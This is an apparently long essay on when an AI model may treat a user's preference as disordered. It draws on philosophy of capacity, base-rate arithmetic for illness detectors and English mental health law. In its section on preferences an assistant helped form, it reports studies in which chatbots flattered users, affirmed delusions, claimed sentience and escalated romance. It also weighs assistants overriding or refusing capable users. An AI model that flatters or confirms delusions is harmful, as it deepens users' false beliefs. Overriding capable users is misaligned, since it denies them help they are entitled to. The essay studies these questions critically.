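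Asking whether a disorder caused a preference seems to avoid judging the preference itself. Suppose a man in a manic episode wants to give away his savings, a wish that begins and ends with the episode. Nobody needs a view on generosity to see that something is wrong. Gough reports that some supporters of this causal account adopted it as a last resort, after failing to explain without circular reasoning what was wrong with the values themselves.

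The causal account misses some cases of anorexia because the desire can predate the disorder, as when someone chooses to lose weight and later falls ill. One could answer that the disorder now sustains the desire even if it didn't start it. Gough has some sympathy for this answer but finds it uninformative without an explanation of what it means to sustain a desire pathologically. Disorders also cause values that nobody would discount. A lawyer who recovers from severe depression and retrains as a psychiatric nurse owes her new vocation to the illness, but it would be absurd to dismiss that vocation as pathological.

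In practice, the causal account easily leads assessors to treat the diagnosis itself as proof that a preference is disordered. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the criticism that assessors presume incapacity because the patient has anorexia, when capacity is what they are supposed to assess.

### Informed reflection

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), distinguished the preferences people show from their "true" preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a related test in a 1991 essay on permissible paternalism. He asked whether a smoker's preference was relevant, settled, "preferred" (one the smoker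 wanted to have) and really the smoker's own. By similar reasoning, a preference is disordered if illness sustains it and informed reflection would end it.

Harsanyi's test works very well for a patient who refuses insulin because a voice has told her it is poison. She wants to live, and without the false belief she would take the insulin. The test works badly where the facts aren't in dispute. A person who has had anorexia for twenty years has had the facts all that time, has probably reflected on them a good deal at other people's insistence, and still values thinness. Harsanyi could reply that they have never reflected in the right state of mind, but whether their state of mind is the right one is what the assessor was trying to find out. The test also counts too many preferences as disordered. Plenty of people would lose their taste for sausages after a day in a slaughterhouse, but that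 doesn't make their current taste for them a symptom.

A patient's later opinion might stand in for ideal reflection. *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010), an interview study of 29 young women, cites earlier evidence that patients can later change their minds about compulsory treatment. This deserves some weight, but treatment may have produced the new opinion as well as revealed it, and a patient who died or never came back can't give one.

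### Settled values

Many philosophers would call a preference disordered when it conflicts with the person's own settled values. The degree to which a preference expresses those values is its authenticity. The usual starting point is Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account, in which people have desires about their desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want to be rid of the craving. An addict who gives in to the craving does something that in one sense they didn't want to do.

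Some people with anorexia describe wanting to eat but being unable to. Harcarik and colleagues quote a patient whose mother brought melon to the hospital. She longed to eat it and her hands shook, but she said, "I just couldn't do it, no matter how hard I tried." If this patient asked an assistant to help her skip a meal, declining would support her own wish to eat.

Passing moods can conflict with settled values too. *Decisional Capacity After Dark* (Appel, 2023) describes a hypothetical patient, Mrs. A, who comes to a hospital at three in the morning with severe chest pain. A nursing aide tells her she has more important things to think about than her cat. Greatly upset, she refuses the tests and demands to go home to arrange for a neighbor to feed it, though she says she knows she could die. She would probably pass a capacity assessment. Appel thinks doctors may sometimes hold such a patient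 overnight to see whether the wish lasts and to ask people who know her. If a neighbor confirms that Mrs. A has often said she would die for the cat, she should be allowed to leave at once. Appealing to the patient's own values is attractive because the decision does not depend on the doctor's opinion of her priorities.

A preference that conflicts with a person's settled values is not necessarily disordered, because people change. A religious conversion or the end of a long marriage can look the same from outside. Settled values may also not be the person's own. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele, professors have a student named Beth brainwashed until she cares only about philosophy and is psychologically identical to her single-minded classmate Ann. Jonathan Pugh holds that a choice is autonomous if it fits the person's present preferences and beliefs, so he accepts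 that Beth's new choices are autonomous, though he thinks the brainwashing a grave wrong. John Christman would ask whether Beth would feel alienated from her values if she thought clearly about how she got them. This test is more appealing, but it assumes that the brainwashing left her ability to object intact.

### Harmful dysfunction

Jerome Wakefield, in *The Concept of Mental Disorder* (1992), defined a disorder as a harmful dysfunction: a mental mechanism fails to do what it evolved to do, and the failure harms the person by the standards of their culture. Wakefield was not defining disordered preferences, but the definition extends easily to preferences that arise from such a dysfunction. Requiring dysfunction as well as harm usefully excludes a dissident's opinions, which may harm the dissident but don't come from a broken mechanism. A failure of the systems that make a starving animal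 seek food, however, seems to be a clear case of dysfunction.

One problem with the theory is that a dysfunction can produce a preference that the person is entitled to act on. Suppose a climber has felt almost no fear since birth because of a brain abnormality. She knows this, allows for it, and loves dangerous routes that would terrify most people. Her preference stems from a dysfunction and may well kill her, but it is hard to see why a guide should treat her as unable to choose. Biologists also know too little about what evolution selected most mental mechanisms to do to tell when one is malfunctioning. And deciding whether a dysfunction is harmful brings back the judgments about the content of preferences that the theory was meant to constrain.

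Harcarik and colleagues give dysfunction a more modest role. They would never infer incapacity from dysfunction alone, but they require some explicable dysfunction of mind or brain before an assessor may attribute incapacity to a problem with the person's ability to value. This requirement helps stop assessors from finding incapacity simply because they dislike what they hear, which seems the right use for it.

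### Tyrannical coherence

Gough argues that severe anorexia can be a counterexample to most of these theories at once. Suppose a woman freely decides, before any illness, to lose some weight. The desire grows until she revises any other wish that conflicts with it. When doctors force her to see that she can't both starve and live, she gives up wanting to live. Her values are now consistent. She endorses her desire to be thin, and would still endorse it if she knew its whole history. By Pugh's standard, any remaining wish to survive would be the one that doesn't fit with her other values. Gough calls this tyrannical coherence, because her values are consistent only as a result of one desire overriding the rest.

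Gough finds three features in a disordered desire. It is fixed, meaning that reasons and other desires barely change it; it has direct force, which makes resisting it an exhausting struggle; and it has "inner influence", the power to reshape other beliefs and desires, as when a craving leads a smoker to believe that one cigarette can't hurt. Fixity alone does no damage. Gough expects always to want to smoke, but finds it easy not to. When a desire is fixed and also has either of the other features, the person loses control of the decision. He therefore proposes a further requirement for decision-making capacity, "non-tyranny", the ability to resist the influence of any given emotion, urge or value on the decision.

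Being unable to act against a preference differs from being unwilling to. For example, Gough is a vegan who doesn't expect to ever eat meat, but he is able to, and a conclusive argument that animals don't suffer would change his mind.

The opposing view is that nobody should question a person's values if they are coherent. *A Value-Neutral Understanding of Capacity* collects the reasons for this view, including that outsiders are poor judges of what makes another person's life go well, and that running one's own life is part of living well. Pugh leans toward giving legal weight to a coherent patient's refusal. Harcarik and colleagues want assessors to test the ability to value without judging the values themselves. The patient must have values, be able to call on them, reason with them, and act on the result. An apathetic depressed patient may fail the first requirement, and the patient with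 the melon fails the last. But Gough's patient has values, uses them and acts on them, so she would seem to pass, much as the patient who wants the amputation does.

Gough openly assumes that such a patient lacks capacity and looks for a principled reason why, so his argument gives Pugh little reason to change his position. It also has awkward results in other cases. The will to live is fixed and forceful in nearly everyone. Gough accepts that if a cancer patient has long planned to stop treatment but balks at the last moment from sheer fear of death, the change of mind isn't autonomous. He adds that treating the patient might still be in their interests, but doctors would still have grounds to discount a frightened person's decision to stay alive, which many people will find unacceptable.

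The test is no more intrusive than current practice. Craigie and Davies show in *Problems of Control* (2019) that English judges already reason about control when the patient has anorexia. One judge found that a patient's fear of gaining weight "overpowers all other thoughts". Gough notes that, on their account, courts rarely extend this reasoning to alcohol dependence, perhaps because society admires thinness and self-denial. An explicit test would at least require assessors to show that a patient can't resist, and to look for the same inability in patients with alcohol dependence.

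### Fasting, and values that outlast an illness

A devout person asks an assistant to help them keep a long religious fast. Both the fasting and the person's calm about it resemble anorexia. Appel would let religious refusals stand without delay because the belief will not change overnight, but anorexia will not change overnight either. Gough's question of whether the desire responds to reasons separates the cases better. Many traditions excuse the sick from fasting, and a believer who would accept that exemption on a doctor's advice is still responding to reasons.

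The fourteenth-century saint Catherine of Siena is harder to classify. She ate almost nothing for years, died at 33, and wrote that she prayed for the grace to eat as other people did. Her fasting expressed her deepest values, but she also said she couldn't stop. Gough's test would count against her capacity to make decisions about food without calling her faith into question. That seems right medically, though Catherine might have objected that people shouldn't be able to resist grace.

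Values can also outlast the illness that produced them. Suppose a man becomes convinced during his first manic episode that he should own very little. Twenty years later he is well, takes lithium, and still lives in two rooms by choice. Before the episode he would have been appalled by this life, and a disorder caused the change. Yet these are now his settled values. He can explain them, and he makes exceptions, such as buying a car when his mother needed driving to the hospital. Discounting these values would mean discounting how he has chosen to live for most of his adult life. Early on, nobody could have known that they would last, and whether his old or new preferences should have prevailed in the meantime is a separate problem.

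### Adaptive preferences

People also come to want less because they can't get more. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls these wants adaptive preferences, and takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades while men got the better-paid work, and who accepted this as the way things were.

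Jayamma may be mentally healthy. Adjusting one's hopes to one's prospects is a healthy ability, and when bad conditions lower those hopes, the remedy is to improve the conditions. If a user tells an assistant not to bother with senior positions because people like them never get those, the assistant should mention the positions anyway and then follow the user's instruction. It should not treat the user as impaired, because that would insult someone who has already been treated unjustly.

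Anorexia complicates this division, because the patient grew up in a society that prizes thin women. Gough rejects the idea that this pressure makes the desire to be thin inauthentic from the start. People absorb their religion, morals and brand of toothpaste in much the same way, so a social origin alone can't discredit a preference.

### Preferences an assistant helped to form

An assistant may have helped to produce the preference it is now judging. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines chat histories, containing 391,562 messages, from 19 people, many of them reached through a support group, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers defined 28 codes, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming feelings, and had a language model apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed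 with human raters nearly as well as the raters agreed with one another.

About 15 percent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70 percent of their messages, attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in over a third, and implied that they were sentient in about a fifth. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became roughly seven times more likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations in which either side expressed romantic interest lasted more than twice as long.

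Moore and colleagues chose these people because things had gone badly for them, and excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the percentages can't be generalized to ordinary users. They also can't show whether the user or the chatbot was leading. A person already becoming ill may seek out flattery, and long conversations give romance more time to appear. But the logs make it hard to assume that the user's convictions were fully formed before the conversations began.

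In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for milder versions of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, or that their value judgments or actions don't reflect their own values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, they mostly measured the potential for such distortion. They found a severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076 percent of conversations from one week of December 2025. At a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would amount to 76,000 conversations daily.

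In the most common mechanism, users brought a suspicion or a sense of mission, the assistant endorsed it (sometimes with the word "CONFIRMED"), and the users built on that endorsement. In a smaller group of cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This complaint is about authenticity and can be explained without illness.

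Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up to potentially distorting conversations more often than to conversations in general. Approval was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the assistant's words and regretted it. So satisfaction is poor evidence that a preference is the user's own, at least before the user has experienced the consequences.

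*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that it becomes unclear what matching a person's preferences means once those preferences change. This is a difficulty for any developer who wants an assistant simply to satisfy preferences, and the paper proposes holding it to the standards of a good assistant instead. A good assistant that had encouraged a user's certainty for fifty messages would be slow to cite that certainty as a symptom. Its first duty would be to say that it had agreed too readily and had no evidence. This would correct the assistant's own mistake without overriding the user, who would remain free to disagree.

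### The person who wants to eat less

Whether the person with anorexia has a disordered preference depends on which account is applied. Their request for help eating less is disordered if judged by its content. After so many years, though, it may be the most authentic thing about them under an account based on settled values. The causal account requires knowing how the preference developed, and the assistant doesn't have that history.

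The assistant would learn more by asking two questions than by listing the medical risks again. It could ask whether the person has had days when they wanted to eat more, and what happened when they tried, and whether anything has ever mattered enough to make them eat. Someone who answers with a story like the one about the melon is divided, and declining to help with the restriction supports a wish they already have. Someone who once ate properly for three months to be well enough for a sister's wedding has shown some control, though perhaps only with that support. The hardest answer to assess is "I could, I just don't want to." Gough admits that patients have reason to say this whether or not it is true, and an assistant can't check.

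Experts haven't settled what makes a preference disordered. Some clinicians have proposed a category of "terminal anorexia" for patients over 30 who have persisted with good treatment, have decision-making capacity, and understand that stopping treatment will lead to death. *Terminal anorexia, treatment refusal and decision-making capacity* argues against the proposal. An AI assistant therefore should not declare that such a person's values are symptoms of the illness.

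The assistant can still decline to help a user plan to restrict food. Declining doesn't force anyone to eat, so it needs less justification than compulsory feeding would. Starvation may also impair thinking, so a plan for eating less could weaken the judgment that the assistant would be claiming to respect. Since the assistant would help a healthy user with a modest diet, its refusal rests on a suspicion of illness, and it should tell the user so plainly. It should remain willing to discuss everything else, including dying, the right to refuse treatment, and subjects unrelated to food.

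### The user who wants agreement

The user who thinks newscasters can read their thoughts has a delusion by the usual definition, which Moore and colleagues quote: a fixed belief that doesn't change in response to conflicting evidence. But wanting someone to agree is a very normal preference, and judging it by its content alone won't reveal anything wrong with it.

Informed reflection is useful here, though it helped little with anorexia. The user presumably wants agreement because they think the belief is true and would like someone else to see it. If an assistant agrees only because it was instructed to, its agreement doesn't show that anyone else finds the belief true. In the conversations about persecution that Sharma and colleagues describe, users kept asking "am I crazy?" alongside their requests for validation. At least some of the time, people who ask that want an answer that wasn't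 decided in advance.

An assistant can often avoid deciding whether a user is ill if it can tell whether the user will take its agreement as sincere. It can play along with a novelist who wants a character to confirm that the newscasters are listening, because the novelist knows the agreement is fiction. Someone who believes the newscasters are listening would take the agreement as sincere, so the assistant should not give it, even if that person is in perfect health. OpenAI's rules let users set a different factual stance but withdraw that freedom where delusions are involved. The rules therefore depend on the user's state of mind in cases that honesty alone could mostly settle.

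The assistant can be honest without arguing, by declining to confirm the belief while still taking seriously how frightening it must be to feel overheard by the television. OpenAI's approved question, whether the newscasters ever failed to mention what the user was thinking, also lets the user show whether any observation could count against the belief. If the user says that God sometimes speaks to them in prayer, the same approach leads to a gentler response, because the assistant has no evidence either way and can say that it doesn't know.

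## How sure one must be before overriding

An assistant seldom knows that a user's judgment is impaired, so it must decide what a weak or strong suspicion allows it to do. Doctors have the same problem with patients, and many apply a stricter standard when more is at stake. Philosophers have argued for forty years over whether that standard should require more ability from the patient or more evidence from the doctor.

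### The sliding scale

The philosopher James Drane proposed in the mid-1980s that doctors use three standards of capacity. For a safe and effective treatment, a patient need only be aware of the situation and go along with the plan. For a treatment with doubtful benefits, the patient must understand the risks and the alternatives. A patient who wants to refuse life-saving treatment must meet the strictest standard by showing that they have thought the refusal through in light of their own beliefs and values.

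Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock turned these steps into a sliding scale in *Deciding for Others* (1989). Theirs is the best-known version of the risk-relative standard, which requires more capacity, or better evidence of it, as the possible harm grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains that such a scale is needed because people's abilities come in degrees but a finding of capacity has to be yes or no, so someone must choose where to draw the line. A low line leaves some impaired patients to harm themselves, while a high one takes decisions away from people who could have made them. Buchanan and Brock reasoned that the first mistake gets worse as the danger grows, so the line should rise with it. The Court of Appeal said similarly in Re T, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

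In *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, Pugh (2024) imagines a patient, Joe, who needs a simple, safe operation for a cancer caught early. Accepting the operation carries little risk, but refusing it could kill him, so on the sliding scale Joe could have the capacity to accept it but not to refuse it. Buchanan and Brock recognized this odd result and accepted it.

Mark Wicclair objected in 1991 that it makes little sense to call a patient competent to accept an operation but not to refuse it, because either choice requires understanding what will happen with the operation and without it. In *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (1990), Culver and Gert likewise sort decisions by the information a person must understand to make them, so accepting and refusing a treatment belong to the same class. Wicclair also worried about abuse, since a doctor who dislikes a refusal could keep raising the standard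 until the patient fails it, and still claim to respect the choices of every competent patient.

Ian Wilks argued in *The Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence* (1997) that the puzzle isn't a real problem. He later compared the patient to an acrobat of middling skill, who may be competent to walk a tightrope with a net but not without one. Critics reply that the net makes the acrobat safer but no more skilled. Pugh finds a deeper flaw in the comparison. Part of being a competent tightrope walker is not falling off, but a person can be competent to run their own life and still choose something dangerous.

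Psychiatrists do use the scale, whatever its logic. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study across three jurisdictions, several of them described "setting the bar" higher when a decision was riskier. In one case, an assessor judged that a woman with anorexia who also had trouble swallowing lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech therapist then reported that the risk of choking was lower than the team had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. Different assessors made the two findings, so the revised risk may not explain all of the change, but it is uncomfortable that new information about her swallowing could affect a judgment about her mental capacity.

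### Asking for better evidence instead

The sliding scale keeps most of its appeal and loses its oddity if risk changes how much evidence of ability is required, rather than how much ability. Douglas (2022), in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*, separates the true standard of competence from the test for it. The true standard is whatever level of ability makes a decision autonomous, and nobody chooses it. The test is an imperfect measure that doctors choose, such as a required score on the MacCAT-T interview. Because doctors mostly offer treatments that are good for the patient, wrongly honoring a refusal usually does more harm than wrongly honoring an acceptance. Douglas concludes that the test for refusing may reasonably be harder to pass.

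Pugh accepts the distinction but wouldn't change the threshold for capacity. A stricter test protects more of the patients who lack capacity, but it also fails more of those who have it. Better evidence can reduce both errors. He adapts a case from the code of practice for the Mental Capacity Act. Elliot has agreed, after long talks with his daughter, to move into a care home. Then he breaks a leg and tells the hospital staff that he won't go back. The nurses think he is depressed and confused. A specialist in old-age psychiatry might find that he isn't depressed, which would support his capacity to decide. His daughter might report that he is contradicting everything he told her, which would count against it. Either piece of evidence would improve the assessment.

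Thorough assessments take up staff time, distress some patients and can weaken a person's trust in their own judgment. Pugh would therefore save them for decisions where a mistake of either kind would be serious. Joe's refusal needs much more checking than his consent. But if the check shows that Joe doesn't understand the operation, he wasn't able to consent to it either, so the asymmetry that bothered Wicclair is gone.

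Wilks had anticipated this move and thought it made no difference. He said that a teacher who sets an easier exam has lowered the standard, whatever the teacher calls it. Pugh answers that an easy exam lets through students who still haven't learned the material. That seems right, and the distinction between passing and having learned is useful in practice, because without it we couldn't ask how often the test is wrong.

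*Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021) also defends the evidence view, and derives it partly from the presumption that patients have capacity. That presumption suits an assistant well. If the assistant demanded better reasoning from the Iceland traveler because the trip is expensive, it would be applying a standard that many healthy travelers would fail. If it asks one more question before charging the card, it keeps the ordinary standard and checks more carefully whether the traveler meets it.

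### A threshold for acting

Douglas says that whoever sets the test should consider how often each mistake will happen and how bad it is. A short calculation does this for a single case. (Douglas calls it a "false positive" when an impaired patient passes the test. For people who build detectors of illness, a false positive is a healthy person whom the detector flags, so "false alarm" and "missed case" are safer terms.)

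Let p be the probability that the user's judgment is impaired. Let H be the harm of overriding someone who is fine, and M the harm of failing to override someone who is impaired. If the assistant overrides, it does harm only when the user is fine, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. If it goes along with the request, the expected harm is p × M. Overriding does less harm on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × H,

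and rearranging gives

p > H / (H + M).

When a missed case and a false alarm are equally harmful, the assistant needs to be more than 50 percent sure, which matches the "more likely than not" standard in English capacity law. It needs to be just over 10 percent sure if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and more than 90 percent sure if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed case.

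The derivation assumes that a correct override prevents all the harm and does none of its own, which is rarely true. Leaving out flights that the traveler can easily find elsewhere prevents very little harm, and phoning a frightened user's estranged father may cause a lot. M should therefore be the harm that the particular override would prevent, minus any harm it would do to an impaired person.

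### What the formula leaves out

Pugh's main objection is that weighing errors in this way gives too little weight to the wrong done to a capable person. Suppose doctors wrongly decide that a Jehovah's Witness lacks capacity and give her the blood transfusion she refused. She lives, and on a narrow count of harms nobody has lost anything, but the doctors have still done something to her body that she had every right to forbid.

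Adding this wrong to H changes the formula's implications. Overruling someone about a life-or-death matter wrongs them more than overruling them about lunch, so H tends to grow with the stakes, as M does. If both double, the threshold stays the same. So a developer can't assume that the assistant may act on a weaker suspicion just because a request is dangerous.

Some people would say that the wrong of overruling a capable person can't go into a sum at all. If M is large enough, the formula permits overriding someone on a 1 percent suspicion of incapacity, and about 99 of every 100 people overruled at that level would be capable. Anyone who rejects hard paternalism should find that difficult to accept. Pugh holds that avoiding disrespect for a capable person's choice takes priority over promoting their welfare, and no value of M can express that priority.

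The formula also compares only overriding and going along, when the assistant could ask a question and decide afterwards. And it counts harm only to the user in the conversation. If other users learn that mentioning a sleepless night can lead to a call to their family, they will stop mentioning it, including those who most need to.

So H/(H+M) is better treated as the minimum suspicion needed to act than as enough to justify acting. Even above that threshold, these other objections still need answers.

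### Why most alarms would be false

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 700 in every million.

A hypothetical detector catches 90 percent of these people (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99 percent of everyone else (its specificity). Both figures are invented. The detector flags 630 of the 700, along with 1 percent of the other 999,300 users, or 9,993 people. Only 630 of the 10,623 flags, about 6 percent, are correct. If the specificity improves to 99.9 percent, the false alarms drop to 999 and the share of correct flags rises to about 39 percent.

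False alarms outnumber correct flags in both cases because far more people can trigger a false alarm than a correct flag. The less specific detector would wrongly flag roughly 8 million of the 800 million or so people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI, like doctors, compares this to screening for a rare disease, and says it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

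False alarms may also affect the estimate. In a population with no psychosis or mania, a detector with 99.9 percent specificity would still flag 0.1 percent of users, which is more than the 0.07 percent OpenAI reports. If the estimate is about right, OpenAI must have used a more specific detector or corrected for the errors. It gives no accuracy figures with the estimate, and it warns that small differences in measurement can change the result considerably.

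The base rate also depends on what the detector examines. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 percent of messages show these signs. If a detector with 99.9 percent specificity judged each message separately, about 8 percent of its flags would be correct. Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent are more common, at 0.15 percent of weekly users. If the same detector looked for those signs in users, about 57 percent of its flags would be correct.

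Suppose that missing a case of psychosis or mania does 20 units of harm, a gentle comment to someone who is fine does 1, and notifying that person's relative does 5. These figures, like the detector, are invented. The threshold for commenting is then 1/21, or about 5 percent, and the threshold for notifying a relative is 5/25, or 20 percent. A flag from the less specific detector barely justifies a comment and falls far short of justifying notification. A flag from the more specific one justifies both.

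That conclusion is premature, because signs of illness don't prove incapacity. Suppose half of the users who really show signs can't make the decision in question, roughly the share of patients with schizophrenia who had an impaired score in the MacArthur study.

| Detector's specificity | Flagged users who really show signs | Flagged users who lack capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 39% | 19% |

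*Illustrative figures, with 90 percent sensitivity and the assumption that half of the users with signs lack capacity.*

A flag from the better detector now falls just short of the 20 percent probability needed to call a relative. A flag from the other detector doesn't reach the 5 percent needed to make a comment. But a comment doesn't override the person's preferences, so signs of illness may be enough to justify one.

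The comparison also assumes that a comment and a phone call prevent equal amounts of harm. If a comment changes what happens only one time in ten, it averts 2 units of harm on average instead of 20, and its threshold rises from 5 percent to 33 percent. A mild override is therefore not always easy to justify, since it may annoy many people without preventing any harm.

Asking a question does much better by this arithmetic. Suppose a user's flag has a 6 percent chance of being right, and the assistant asks how they have been sleeping. If ill people give the user's answer ten times as often as well people do, the probability rises to about 39 percent, as much as it would if false alarms were cut tenfold. If well people give that answer ten times as often ("We have a newborn"), the probability falls below 1 percent. This one-message check is a small-scale example of Pugh's case for better evidence.

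The Iceland traveler isn't a random user, and what they have volunteered about themselves should put the assistant's suspicion well above 0.07 percent. But if those statements triggered the detector, the assistant has already counted them as evidence and needs new evidence to become more confident.

### How well language models recognize illness

Most published tests measure how a model responds to a person in distress, which is only indirect evidence of how well it tells distressed people from others. OpenAI tested models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave the kind of response OpenAI wanted in 92 percent of them, compared with 27 percent for the previous version. On a similar set about suicide and self-harm, the October version scored 91 percent and the previous version 77 percent.

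OpenAI chose conversations likely to draw out bad responses, so the failure rates overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. More importantly, the scores barely measure false alarms, so a model that treated every user as fragile might do very well on conversations with fragile users. OpenAI's clinician raters also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a response was desirable, so it's unclear what a perfect score would mean.

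Moore and colleagues' study of delusional chat logs comes closer to testing whether a model can recognize delusions, since the model that labeled the messages largely matched human raters. But the study included no logs from people without delusions, so the result is encouraging only about finding delusional messages among people already known to have them. It doesn't show how many of the other 999,300 users the model would flag.

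Models can also miss signs that a person would probably catch. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a test in which GPT-5 is told to act as a therapist. The user mentions having just lost a job and asks for bridges over 25 meters tall, and GPT-5 lists some. This is a single example, but it shows why detecting suicidal distress involves more than spotting the word "suicide".

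Long conversations are harder to test. Harmful conversations in real life often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, and the tests described here are much shorter. Morrin and colleagues describe Psychosis-bench, which uses scripted scenarios of 12 turns each. A second model scores every reply for whether it confirms a delusion, enables harm or offers help. Another system, SIM-VAIL, simulates users with one of five vulnerabilities, including psychosis and mania, over at most 10 turns. OpenAI's test on suicide and self-harm runs for 40 turns. In that test, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 got worse as the conversation lengthened, while the October version stayed fairly steady.

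*Chatbot psychosis* (Kumari and Otermans, 2026), an editorial in a British psychiatry journal, states flatly that chatbots can't detect an escalating psychotic episode during prolonged use. It cites a 2025 study of responses to psychotic prompts, but developers have since replaced the models of that time, so the claim may be out of date. Its advice that safeguards shouldn't rely on automated detection alone will stay valid longer, because even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when the condition is this rare. The false alarms are also a reason to have a person review the detector's flags.

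None of these tests requires a model to judge whether a user can make a particular decision. In a direct test, models and trained assessors would interview the same patients about the same choices, and researchers would compare their findings. MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity*, discuss using AI to assess capacity but test no model. They think AI could soon screen patients for a fuller assessment, or catch cases where a doctor has simply explained things badly, but they doubt that it will replace human assessors soon.

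Even with a direct test, researchers would have trouble getting the two numbers that the base-rate calculation needs. To measure specificity, they must know which people are really fine, and MacIntyre and colleagues point out that no gold standard exists for capacity. Researchers can measure how often a model agrees with psychiatrists, but this is only a proxy for accuracy. Psychiatrists agree well with one another when they follow a structured interview and can agree poorly when they don't.

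### What a conversation can't show

Morrin and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, write that "we cannot reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript". A settled person and a highly agitated one can type nearly the same words. The patients at greatest risk sometimes say the least, and a patient whose thoughts are hard to follow may be in no danger. So Morrin and colleagues want researchers to record what the text leaves out, such as how certain the person feels, how they sleep that night and what they do the next day.

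Without such information, the assistant can't tell whether someone has been awake for two nights or is exaggerating, and it usually doesn't know what is normal for them. A friend would know whether the traveler has talked about universal truths since college or only started this week. An assistant that remembers past conversations has some of that history, but only the part the user typed, and family members may share an account.

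An assistant may mistake fiction for a user's own symptoms. A novelist drafting a manic narrator, for example, may paste in a page of first-person prose without explanation. The assistant can ask whether it is for a story, but a user who is unwell and wants to avoid a lecture may falsely say yes.

Religious statements are harder to judge because the user means them sincerely. "God told me to leave my job" may be a symptom, or it may be how a future minister describes a calling, in words their friends would also use. Morrin and colleagues mention users who report a "spiritual awakening" through a chatbot, which isn't a recognized mental illness but can still seriously disrupt a person's life. The assistant would do better to ask how the user plans to support themselves than to try to classify the experience.

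A person's language can also be misread. Someone who writes "I'm dead" usually means that something is funny. A person writing quickly in a second language, or in a dialect that drops words standard English requires, may produce sentences that resemble disorganized thought. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a writer's tone, syntax and demographic markers changed the treatment that models recommended. It also cites work showing that patients' demographic group and social position affected how often models sent them to urgent care.

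Flathers and colleagues audited 41 models by giving them the same 19 cases, written as a clinician, a relative or the patient might write them, and collected 35,055 answers. Many of the models gave clinicians something like a consultation and gave everyone else simpler, more hedged advice. The clinician's version used clipped medical shorthand and the patient's had misspellings and missing apostrophes, so the audit can't separate the effect of who is asking from the effect of how they write. In ordinary use the two usually go together, but a patient who writes like a clinician may well get franker answers.

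Training a model on records of past human judgment won't necessarily correct such differences. MacIntyre and colleagues report that doctors request capacity assessments disproportionately often for patients from marginalized groups, and they warn that a model trained on those records could repeat or worsen the pattern.

Small differences in accuracy between groups can matter a lot when the condition is rare. Suppose the detector has 99.9 percent specificity for people who write standard English and 99 percent for speakers of some dialect, and that the illness is equally common in both groups. A flag is then correct 39 percent of the time for the first group and 6 percent for the second. Under the earlier harm figures, and leaving aside capacity, a policy of notifying a relative after every flag would meet the 20 percent threshold for the first group and fall far below it for the second. If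 most users write standard English, the detector's overall accuracy will still look fine. A developer who wanted one rule for everyone would have to require enough evidence to meet the threshold in the group where the detector is least accurate. The assistant would then miss more ill people in both groups.

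## What mental health law permits and requires

A state that confines people to hospitals for their own good also has to choose between missed cases and false alarms, and a false alarm can keep a well person confined for months. Many mental health statutes allow compulsory care when someone has a mental disorder and there is a risk to them or to others, without requiring doctors to first establish whether the person has capacity. Doctors can therefore sometimes detain and medicate a patient who would pass any capacity assessment.

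### Grounds for detention in England and Wales

The main statute is the *Mental Health Act 1983*. Sections 2 and 3 allow hospitals to detain patients, and neither mentions capacity. Section 2 allows detention for assessment for up to 28 days if the patient's disorder warrants it and the patient ought to be detained for their own health or safety or to protect others. Section 3 allows longer detention for treatment if the treatment is available, is necessary for the patient's health or safety or to protect others, and cannot be provided without detention. Mental Health Law Online's *Section 3* gives the time limits as six months at first, another six on renewal, and then a year at a time.

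These grounds are broad, since "health" includes mental health. A man in a manic episode might qualify because his illness will get worse at home, even if nobody expects him to come to physical harm.

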